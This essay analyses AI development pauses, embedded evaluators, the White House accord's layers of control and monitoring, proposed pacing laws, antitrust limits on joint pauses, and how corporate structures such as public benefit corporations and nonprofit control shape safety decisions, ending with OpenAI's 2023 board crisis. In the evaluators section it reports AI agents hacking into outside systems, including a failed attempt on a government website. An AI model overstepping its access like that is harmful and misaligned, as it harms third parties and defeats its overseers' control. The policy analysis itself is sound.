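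That is a real sacrifice for a company with little good news. In the second quarter, OpenAI's revenue grew 18% to $6.7 billion while its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and investors told reporters they were disappointed. Altman still expected to release a new model soon, but said the pause would delay later ones. In September he also said OpenAI would postpone its own stock listing until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, so the postponement didn't necessarily leave it short of money.

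Sceptics whom 刘 quotes pointed out that outsiders can't see what evidence OpenAI relied on in deciding to resume. They also wondered whether "paused for safety" might become a standard explanation for a training run that had gone badly. OpenAI said in September that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", so the condition depends on the company's own confidence. If OpenAI published the new safety requirements that it says could slow its releases, and each model's results, outsiders could judge whether a release met them.

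### Anthropic's delay, and the estimate of two to three days

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data.) The company wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it, and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that he might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

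He announced other measures on the same day. Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones.

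The pause on general releases costs Anthropic some sales but leaves it free to use the models itself. The 14-day wait partly addresses that problem by giving staff time to test a model before it helps build its successor.

It is hard to tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying training. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Yet Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. Investors evidently didn't expect the company to lose its position, although share prices move for many reasons and rumours of a code-breaking breakthrough were going round that weekend. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would be using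 its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that moving so many researchers to safety was a sacrifice in itself. The transfers are more convincing evidence of a sacrifice than the delay, because skilled researchers are scarce and a company has little reason to move a hundred of them for show.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports AI Futures Project modelling in which the pretraining delay postpones the arrival of dangerous systems by a median of only 2 to 3 days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. On that estimate, each day gained requires two or three weeks of delayed pretraining.

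The effect is so small because research continues in the meantime. Staff can run smaller experiments and keep improving existing models. When the big run starts in January, it can use better methods than it would have used in November, which makes up for much of the lost time.

The 14-day wait does more, because it slows how each model speeds up work on the next. Lifland projects that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the takeoff, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The wait is one third as long as the training delay, but it would delay the full automation of AI research by roughly five to seven times as much. But Anthropic has adopted the wait only as an experiment, and it decides for itself which models advance the frontier. It could weaken the wait without breaking its commitment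 by making many small improvements that it didn't count as advances.

Lifland's estimate covers how much time the delay gains, not how it affects safety. If Anthropic's staff use the six weeks to make the weights much harder to steal, the delay could prevent a disaster even if the next dangerous capability arrived on nearly the same day. But if Lifland is right, governments and other companies would gain only two or three days to prepare, in which they can do very little.

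Anthropic made these decisions nine months after dropping its promise to pause, so a developer can evidently hold back without a promise that requires it. Such a developer can also resume whenever it likes. Neither company's delay involves an outsider with the knowledge to judge whether the reasons for resuming are good enough.

### What the employees asked for

In July 2026, more than 1,200 staff of the leading developers signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier", including Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. They said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

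The signatories didn't ask any company to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option to pause but didn't want a pause. This helps explain why people from rival companies could all sign, since an executive who intended to keep developing AI as fast as possible lost nothing by asking for better ways to slow down. Still, the request was sensible, because nobody had a reliable way to check whether a rival had slowed down.

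The government had already shown that it didn't need such tools to hold back a model. Nolan reports that the Trump administration used export controls to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks and made OpenAI delay the full launch of GPT-5.6. It had published few rules, so the companies couldn't easily predict what would trigger the next intervention or how to avoid it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

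Developers can let in outside evaluators without waiting for rivals or Congress. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like an employee's and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, the company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

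OpenAI adopted a similar practice about a month after Anthropic, which fits Anthropic's idea of a race to the top. But OpenAI might have wanted outside evaluators anyway, because it had spent the autumn explaining why its agents were breaking into other people's systems.

Outsiders would probably find things that a company misses or keeps to itself. Condon reports that Transluce identified agents, apparently OpenAI's, that had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI has not confirmed this. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An evaluator who had seen those warnings could at least have asked about them.

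The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power. An examiner works for a regulator that can fine the bank or restrict its business, while METR can only report what it finds. And because each developer invited its evaluators in, it could presumably ask them to leave.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, together with OpenAI's Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

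- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent it from getting into other people's systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the controls again.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

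The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

The accord provides for more checking than a safety policy does, but it contains fewer commitments to check. It sets no capability threshold at which a company must stop and no limit on speed, which is why it doesn't slow the race in Gan's model. Its most useful element may be the board committee, because directors can overrule a chief executive. How useful the committee is depends on who the directors are and who can remove them.

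Trump showed little interest in going further. A few days before the signing, he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", although he had just agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers. Any binding rule would probably have to come from Congress or the states.

### Amodei's five principles and the charge of capture

Amodei's November essay proposed such a law. It would rest on five principles:

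1. Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations that they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
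4. A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, and a qualified agency could make the wait much longer.
5. The law would pace the frontier by, in words that Ortutay (2026) quotes in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, "blocking the training or deployment" of models that reach certain capabilities without matching progress in safety and security.

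These would restore the threshold, the safeguard and the duty to stop, with someone other than the developer as the judge. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he doesn't want companies to escape lawsuits just because they complied with the rules. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with him on both points.

Anthropic's experimental wait is less than a quarter as long as the shortest one Amodei proposes for everyone. The difference fits his preference for rules that bind every developer, but it also shows how little the company will do about this danger without a law. Lifland projects that a 60-to-90-day wait, if it began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months.

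Lifland supports the first three principles and likes the waiting period, though he would make it longer. He disagrees with the fifth. Blocking models with inadequate safety requires someone to decide what is adequate, and he thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to prevent constant disputes. The AI Futures Project would rather cap the computing power that developers use for AI research, which inspectors could measure without first agreeing on how dangerous a model is. Lifland also doubts that a domestic slowdown can make the risk very small. He thinks this would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore require an international agreement.

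Sacks attacked the plan from the opposite side, calling it "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term means that an industry, or its largest companies, gets rules written for its own benefit. There is a reasonable case for suspicion. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford audits, licensed testers and a compliance department much more easily than a start-up can. A leading company also benefits if the law keeps everyone roughly where they are. Amodei made the proposal eleven days after Anthropic went public.

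But parts of the proposal are hard to explain as capture. A company looking for protection would normally want a federal law that overrode state laws and shielded it from lawsuits, and Amodei argues against both. He would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs. The waiting period would restrict the leader most if the law measured "significantly more capable" against the best existing models, because a company still catching up could continue without waiting. Whether the final law favours Anthropic will depend partly on where it sets the thresholds, who pays for the testing, and whether a small developer with a harmless model has to comply.

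The charge can also be true without making the law a bad one. Rules that protect the largest companies from new competitors may still reduce the risk of catastrophe, as Gan's finding about additional developers suggests. Legislators would then have to decide how much market power to accept in exchange for the lower risk.

### Why developers can't simply sign an agreement to pause

A joint pause could violate American competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts judge most such agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against their harms. But they normally treat agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal regardless of any benefits. Felstead thinks an agreement to delay or limit AI models could fall into this stricter category, because it restricts what the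 companies produce.

He applies the law to a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett (2023), in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause similar work until adequate precautions are in place. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the plan, which carry very different legal risks.

| Version | How it works | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
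| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract to pause when any of them fails a test | Considerable, because it looks like a restriction of output |
| Shared auditor | Each signs separately with the same auditor, who tells all of them when to pause | Uncertain, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help the defence |
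| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | None under competition law |

OpenAI's Assist Clause could have the same problem. The company is free to stop competing at any time, but once it negotiates terms with the rival it has promised to help, the two may have an agreement to restrict output.

Conditional promises are harder to classify. If Anthropic publicly offered to pause once OpenAI did, and OpenAI then paused, each could say it had acted alone. Courts have held that companies don't break Section 1 merely by watching each other and reacting. But a plaintiff might argue that a public offer followed by acceptance amounts to an agreement, and the Federal Trade Commission has treated even unanswered invitations to collude as unfair competition. The Justice Department, state attorneys general and private parties can all sue, so reassurance from one official wouldn't rule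 out a lawsuit.

Some cooperation is much safer. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and neither gave up any sales by doing so. Developers can probably also share information about incidents and safety methods if they leave out prices and product plans. The regular meetings under the White House accord should be defensible if the companies discuss how to test a model, but much less so if they discuss when to release one.

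Congress could remove most of the antitrust difficulty with a joint pause by requiring developers to pause under stated conditions or by exempting certain safety agreements. Until it does, the developers have a fair excuse for not signing a joint pause, but antitrust law has never prevented any of them from promising to pause alone.

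## What public-benefit status and nonprofit control change

A developer that wants to pause alone doesn't need permission from antitrust authorities, but it does need its directors to agree. Directors hire the chief executive, can overrule the staff, and have reason to please whoever can remove or sue them. In an ordinary company those people are the shareholders, while the external risks of the company's systems fall on others. OpenAI and Anthropic have each adopted legal forms meant to correct this mismatch.

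The table compares four arrangements under the law of Delaware, where both companies are incorporated. The entries on public benefit corporations follow the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the original version of the arrangement in the last column. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who wrote that description, helped draft the arrangement as Anthropic's outside lawyers.

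| | Ordinary company | Public benefit corporation | Company under nonprofit control | Company with a special trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What may directors weigh? | Mainly shareholders' financial interests | Shareholders' finances, the interests of people the company materially affects, and its stated public benefit | Whatever the company's own form allows, while the nonprofit's directors must pursue its charitable purpose | Whatever the company's own form allows (Anthropic is a public benefit corporation) |
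| Who appoints and removes them? | Shareholders | Shareholders | The nonprofit, whose board usually picks its own successors | Trustees choose a majority, and shareholders choose the rest |
| Who can sue? | Shareholders | Over the balance of interests, only shareholders with 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less | The company's shareholders, and the state attorney general if the nonprofit neglects its purpose | The company's shareholders. The company and some large, long-standing shareholders can also enforce the trust |
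| Who profits? | Shareholders | Shareholders | The company's shareholders, including the nonprofit if it owns shares, though it must spend its gains on its purpose | Shareholders, but not the trustees |
| Who can amend the rules? | Directors and shareholders together | The same people, with no special vote needed to give up the status | The nonprofit, under the attorney general's supervision, with any shareholder vote the company's charter requires | Trustees and shareholders together, or a large enough majority of shareholders alone |

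A company can combine these forms, as OpenAI and Anthropic both do. With public-benefit status alone, shareholders still choose the directors, and Anthropic gave this as its reason for adding the trust. The status legally allows directors to balance the public interest against profit, but it doesn't make them answer to the public or give them an incentive to strike that balance.

### A duty that outsiders can't enforce

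Under the Delaware Code, directors of a public benefit corporation "shall" balance the three interests in the table. That sounds like an order, but the same statute leaves very few people able to enforce it:

- Directors owe no duty to people who would gain from the public benefit or whom the company's conduct affects. The victims of an AI-assisted attack couldn't sue the directors for striking the wrong balance, though they might still sue the company for negligence.
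- Shareholders can sue over the balance only if they own enough shares, alone or together.
- Directors are safe if their decision is informed and disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company doesn't by itself make a director interested, even if the shares are worth billions.
- The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to shareholders, and the board sets the standards it reports against.

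The ownership requirement for suing is much lower at a listed company. At OpenAI's reported valuation of $1.25 trillion, shareholders would need about $25 billion worth of shares to sue. Anthropic is listed, so its shareholders would need only $2 million worth, which a few worried employees could pool. Anthropic's stock listing therefore made its balancing duty much easier to enforce, though it also brought in thousands of new owners with an interest in profit. But only shareholders can sue, and few of them will object to the company making too much money.

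Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013. Weil, a law firm, counts nearly two dozen that are publicly traded or preparing to be. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026) describes the first Delaware ruling on their directors' duties, made in July 2026. A private company had run short of capital and sold convertible debt to two of its existing investors, whose stake would grow from about 25% to nearly 85% when they converted it. Other shareholders sued the directors who had negotiated the deal, mainly for not checking properly whether the market offered better terms.

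When an ordinary Delaware company sells control, its directors have to seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders. The judge held that directors of a public benefit corporation can't have this as their only aim, and dismissed the claims. Simmerman and colleagues conclude that an informed and disinterested board with a rational purpose should have a great deal of freedom. (Simmerman is also one of the lawyers who helped draft Anthropic's trust.)

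That freedom would leave directors fairly safe from shareholders who objected to their decision, whether they held back a profitable but dangerous model or recklessly released it. The plaintiffs in the 2026 case wanted a better price, so the ruling doesn't show what would happen to a board that gave the public too little weight.

Ordinary company boards already have some of the freedom that public-benefit status gives. Courts rarely second-guess their business decisions, so they could refuse a dangerous project to protect the company's reputation. Public-benefit status matters most when refusing would plainly cost shareholders money, such as when a less careful rival offers a very high price for the whole company.

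Nonprofit control allows a state attorney general to act for the public by going to court if the charity neglects its purpose. Nobody has this power over an ordinary public benefit corporation. Delaware's attorney general has spoken of an "ongoing duty to hold OpenAI accountable", especially on safety, according to Delaware News (2025). But an attorney general has many other duties and would have to learn of a dangerous internal model before objecting to it.

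### One decision under different rules

Suppose a project would earn a company 10 but carries a 5% chance of a disaster that would cost the company 50 and the rest of the world 5,000. The company can't lose more than it owns, and Trout points out that an expected government rescue would limit its loss further. If a rescue cut the company's loss from 50 to 20, the project would look even better to shareholders.

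Since the statute sets no weight for the world's loss, let this board count 5% of it, or 250.

| Who decides | Expected value | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shareholders, counting only their own loss | 10 − 5% × 50 = +7.5 | Proceed |
| A board that counts 5% of the world's loss | 10 − 5% × (50 + 250) = −5 | Refuse |
| The same board, if it believes rivals would create a 4% chance of the disaster anyway | 10 − 1% × (50 + 250) = +7 | Proceed |

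In the last row, the board cares about the public as much as before, but it holds the project responsible only for raising the chance of disaster from 4% to 5%. The project's value is then almost what shareholders alone would have calculated. A company's legal form can make its board count losses to the public, but this can have little effect on the calculation if the board believes another developer would build the system anyway.

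This board would go ahead if it believed rivals would create more than about a 1.7% chance of the disaster, which is only a third of the risk from its own project. A board that counted the world's loss in full would still refuse if it put the rival risk at 4%, because the value of proceeding would be −40.5. It would proceed only if it put that risk above 4.8%. Giving the public more weight therefore makes a board harder to persuade with the replacement argument. But a board that counted only 2% of the world's loss would proceed without any belief about rivals (+2.5), and Delaware law would probably protect that board as well as the one that refused.

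The calculation also depends on whether the rivals' 4% risk is separate from the project's. If it exists whether or not the company goes ahead, the project adds nearly its full 5%. Its value is then about −4.4, and the board should refuse. Directors who know that rivals are also dangerous could easily make the mistake of assuming that those rivals would do the project if the company didn't.

None of the four forms requires directors to test their beliefs about rivals. Directors will usually get their information from executives who want to build the next model. An independent director could ask for evidence from outside the company, but would first have to suspect that the company's estimate of its rivals was wrong.

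### Why nonprofits exist

Henry Hansmann, a legal scholar, gave an influential explanation in 1980 of why buyers might trust a nonprofit more than a business with owners. Buyers often can't judge what they are paying for. Someone who gives money to feed people in another country can't see whether the food arrives, and the family of a frail patient can't easily judge the nursing. A business with owners could provide less than it promised and keep the difference, a problem Hansmann called contract failure. A nonprofit may earn a surplus but can't distribute it to the people who control it, so they have less reason to cheat.

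The theory fits AI development in one respect, because outsiders can't see how carefully a developer tests its internal models. But Hansmann was explaining how to protect people who pay for something, and an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who have no contract with the developer. Removing owners takes away one reason to impose risk on strangers, but a nonprofit's leaders may still want prestige, larger budgets or the satisfaction of being first. And when a nonprofit controls a for-profit company, the company's executives and researchers may still own shares.

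### Companies that foundations own

Several large European companies, including Bosch and Rolex, belong to foundations. The arrangement is especially common in Denmark, where such companies employ roughly 5% of the workforce. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared Danish foundation-owned companies with companies that had other kinds of owners. The foundations kept their companies longer and replaced managers less often. Their companies also borrowed less, scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour and survived longer.

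Patience of this kind could matter for safety, because a patient owner would be more willing to pay now to prevent a disaster later. Thomsen and colleagues cite evidence that American managers discount the future at about twice their companies' cost of capital. If the cost of capital is 8%, a loss of 100 in ten years should count as 46 today, but a manager who discounts at 16% would count it as 23.

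A patient owner may still not care about harm to strangers. An industrial foundation's main goal is usually to preserve its company, so in the worked decision it might take the company's loss of 50 very seriously and still ignore the world's loss of 5,000. Founders who give their company to a foundation may also have run it cautiously beforehand, so the foundation may not have caused all of the difference.

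Research also suggests drawbacks to foundation ownership. According to *Performance Drivers in Foundation Owned Firms II* (2023), theory predicts that board members with less to gain from profit will monitor managers less, and that companies unable to sell shares to the public will be short of capital and grow more slowly. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023) reviews the evidence and nevertheless finds the model financially sustainable. It reports that these companies pay staff well and dismiss them less often, but that success needs a climate of good governance that "cannot be taken for granted".

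Leading AI developers would find it hard to keep their debt as low as the Danish companies do. A financially cautious foundation would probably never have let Anthropic sign its enormous contracts for computing power, and without them Anthropic could not have competed with the other leading developers.

### Hospitals and care homes

Hospitals provide better evidence on harm, because nonprofit and for-profit ones do the same work and researchers can count deaths. *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals* (McHugh, Lasater and colleagues, 2026) compared 143 for-profit and 798 nonprofit hospitals in ten US states. It used 2024 records of more than 1.17 million admissions under Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, and adjusted for differences between patients and between hospitals.

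Among medical patients, for-profit ownership was associated with a 1.13 percentage-point higher risk of dying within 30 days (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 1.73), or about 11 more deaths per 1,000 patients. Among surgical patients, the difference was 0.48 points. Staffing may be part of the reason. In for-profit hospitals, 71% of nurses considered their staffing unsafe, compared with 54% in nonprofits. Staffing accounted statistically for 40% of the difference in deaths among medical patients and 45% among surgical patients.

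The for-profit hospitals had an average operating margin of 6.9%, compared with -1.8% for the nonprofits, so they were not short of money. The study's findings are roughly what Hansmann would predict, because patients can't easily tell whether a ward has enough nurses. But the study covers only one point in time, so it can't prove that ownership caused the deaths. Patients at the for-profit hospitals may have been sicker in ways the records don't show, and unhappy nurses may judge their staffing more harshly.

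Other studies mostly point the same way, though less clearly. *Does Ownership Matter?* (Herrera, Rada and colleagues, 2014), as summarised in *Comparing public and private providers*, found from nine systematic reviews that both deaths and payments were higher at for-profit providers than at nonprofits, but found no significant difference in quality or efficiency. *Association of long-term care facility ownership and location on residents' mortality* found that residents of for-profit care homes in metropolitan Australia had a 13% higher risk of death than residents of nonprofit ones, but found no significant difference in unplanned hospital stays.

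One American study of heart attack patients had partly opposite results. *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction* reports that 6.26% of patients died during their first stay in for-profit hospitals, compared with 6.53% in nonprofits, although the for-profit hospitals' patients were readmitted more often. McHugh and colleagues also counted deaths after discharge, which may explain some of the difference in results.

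These studies make it likely that the profit motive does some harm where customers can't judge quality, but the effect is modest. Before any adjustment, the 30-day death rate in McHugh and colleagues' data was 9.9% in for-profit hospitals and 8.8% in nonprofits, so even a complete change of ownership might reduce the risk by only about a tenth. The gap between for-profit and nonprofit AI developers might be larger, because most of the harm from a hospital's bad decision falls on its own patients, who can complain, sue or go elsewhere. But the nonprofit hospitals had no outside shareholders, unlike OpenAI, which has many.

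### How money and talent wear down a mission

A company's legal form can restrain it only while it can pay for computing power and researchers. Investors who could put their money into an ordinary company will want something in return for accepting a mission that might reduce their profits. In 2025 Altman said it would "maybe be easier" for OpenAI to raise money as a "fully normal company", according to Fortune (2025), though he added that OpenAI didn't want to become one.

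The pressure can have an effect even if nobody's values change. Suppose two developers start with equal computing power. One doubles it every year, while the other triples it because investors prefer its terms. After three years, the first has only 23% of their combined computing power. It may have kept every promise, but it now has much less influence over what happens. Its directors will notice the decline early and may relax the mission to stop it.

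Researchers can also move to whichever company offers them more. In one week in June 2026, Google lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led its Gemini models, to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-prediction system AlphaFold, to Anthropic. In *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026), engineers blamed aggressive poaching, frustration at falling behind on coding, and some colleagues' desire for shares in rivals before those companies went public. A public benefit corporation can offer staff shares, which a pure nonprofit cannot, but those shares give staff a personal reason to oppose anything that lowers the share price.

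Still, a mission can attract people. Jeff Dean, Google's longtime chief scientist for AI, left in August 2026 to start a public benefit corporation called Discovery Loop. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) quotes him explaining that the company might make decisions that don't serve its purest financial interests. Three senior colleagues joined him. Google is investing in the company and will supply its cloud computing, so a company founded partly to escape commercial pressure still depends on a large commercial backer.

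### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

DeepMind tried to get similar protection after Google bought it in 2014. Its founders negotiated for years for more autonomy, and one idea was to use a legal structure that nonprofits use. They thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without agreeing.

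DeepMind kept some independence in practice, but this depended on Google's goodwill and Demis Hassabis's standing. Seven months after saying at Davos that a slower pace might be better, Hassabis gave up day-to-day control and became DeepMind's chairman. The new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. According to Axios, Kavukcuoglu promised staff that the mission "does not change" and demanded "absolute intention and velocity". Several engineers told Nolan they feared that DeepMind was losing its separation from its parent. Google disputes this and says DeepMind keeps its autonomy in research.

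Belonging to an ordinary company has one advantage for safety. Google has huge revenue from other businesses, so it can survive falling behind in AI for a while. It carried on after Gemini 3.5 Pro missed three release dates in 2026, whereas a similar delay might frighten the investors a start-up depends on. Google could therefore be more patient than its smaller rivals, but Pichai told staff in August that "we have to accelerate all this work".

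Meta has neither a public-benefit duty nor a nonprofit controlling it. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of its votes through dual-class shares, some of which carry more votes than others. Thomsen and colleagues note that Google also has dual-class shares. A founder with this much power can ignore shareholders who want a dangerous project to go ahead, which ordinary directors would find difficult. But nobody can replace the founder if he wants the project himself, so Meta's caution depends mostly on Zuckerberg's judgment.

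A company can easily abandon public-benefit status, as Elon Musk's xAI did. It began in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation with the stated aim of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment". According to The Decoder, Nevada law required it to have an outsider assess its progress every year and to publish a report. CNBC later found from state records that xAI had dropped the status by May 2024, when Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own mission. xAI didn't announce the change, and a year later Fortune still listed it among the AI companies with a public-benefit form.

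xAI now belongs to SpaceX, whose shareholders have far less power than those of a listed public benefit corporation in Delaware. Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX bars anyone with less than 3% of its shares from suing directors on the company's behalf. At its expected valuation, that meant holding at least $45 billion worth, and probably only Musk owned enough. His votes also protect him from removal as chief executive. Musk has backed calls to pace AI development, and he could slow xAI down without fear of a shareholder revolt. If he decides to race instead, SpaceX's other shareholders can do little except sell.

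## OpenAI: from nonprofit control to a public benefit corporation

Musk also helped to found OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a Delaware charity with no shareholders. It aimed to develop AI "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", as quoted in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019). Its founders "irrevocably" dedicated its assets to that purpose, according to a letter from California's justice department described by The Markup (2025). By June 2026 it had become a company valued at $852 billion, according to *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026). Its directors, two state attorneys general and a federal court all had some power to stop this change. The directors tried once and failed, while the attorneys general blocked one plan and attached conditions to the next.

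### The Charter and the profit cap

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and included the Assist Clause, a promise to stop competing with a careful project close to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and start helping it. It also wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. The Charter therefore gave directors an ongoing reason to stay ahead and a duty to stop competing in some circumstances, but only OpenAI could decide when those circumstances had arrived.

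OpenAI has never done so, and it may no longer intend to. Euronews (2026) reported that the company left the promise out of a new set of principles in April 2026. The Charter, which includes the promise, is still on OpenAI's website.

OpenAI soon needed more money to stay in front than it could raise as a charity. In March 2019, it announced a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn a limited return, and the nonprofit would own everything above the limit. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment, and OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, Altman said in 2021 that the caps had fallen to single-digit multiples.

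OpenAI later explained that the cap was also a safety measure, because investors with no limit on their gains might want to risk deploying something "potentially catastrophically dangerous". Suppose a cautious plan is certain to make the $10 million stake worth $900 million, while a reckless plan has an even chance of making it worth $5 billion or nothing. Without a cap, the reckless plan is worth $2.5 billion on average, so the investor prefers it. A $1 billion cap reduces that average to $500 million, which makes the cautious plan the better choice for the investor.

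But the cap works this way only when the company is already close to it. If the cautious plan led to $90 million and the reckless one to an even chance of $500 million, the investor would gamble with or without the cap. A limit of 100 times their investment can't have restrained investors much in OpenAI's early years. By the time it might have restrained them, OpenAI had reportedly agreed to raise the caps by 20% a year from 2025, which would have doubled them about every four years.

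The nonprofit's formal powers were more impressive. Its board controlled the company, and only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it. Directors with a stake could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result.

### Five days in November 2023

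On November 17, 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. The board said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, who lost the chairmanship and resigned from the company that day.

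The four were within their legal rights, and the nonprofit had no owners who could overrule them. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in the company and, according to The Decoder, reportedly had a claim to about 49% of its profits. But it had no vote, and it learned of the decision just before the public did.

Employees had more influence than Microsoft had under its contract. Investors were about to buy some of the employees' shares at a valuation of around $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt. At that valuation, a 0.01% stake was worth $8.6 million on paper. OpenAI had introduced equity pay in 2019 to compete for researchers, and that equity now gave them a reason to oppose the board.

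On November 20 Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group, and it offered jobs to colleagues who wanted to follow. Microsoft already had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology. More than 700 of about 770 OpenAI employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it and said he regretted his part in Altman's dismissal.

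The board reinstated Altman five days after dismissing him. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a software executive, became chairman.

The directors faced the replacement argument inside their own company. They had the legal power to choose the chief executive, but they couldn't make employees work for the person they chose. If they kept to their decision, the same people would probably build the same systems at Microsoft, where no nonprofit could stop them. Some employees may have been bluffing, but the directors could find out only by risking the organisation they were responsible for.

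Sutskever later testified, in a deposition for a lawsuit Musk brought, that the directors had discussed merging with Anthropic that weekend and letting its leaders take over. The talks ended without an agreement. In 2019 OpenAI had said it would merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors got nothing, but these talks were more a search for new management than an attempt to honour the Charter, since nobody thought Anthropic was about to build AGI.

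People still disagree about why the board acted. Sutskever testified that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of persistent lying, though some of his evidence was second-hand. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had misled the board for years. She said the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter and that Altman gave them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate and published only a summary of its findings. According to the summary, the firm found that a breakdown in trust led to the dismissal, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal.

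These accounts can be reconciled. Even if no particular safety dispute led to the dismissal, a board can't oversee safety when it can't trust what its chief executive tells it.

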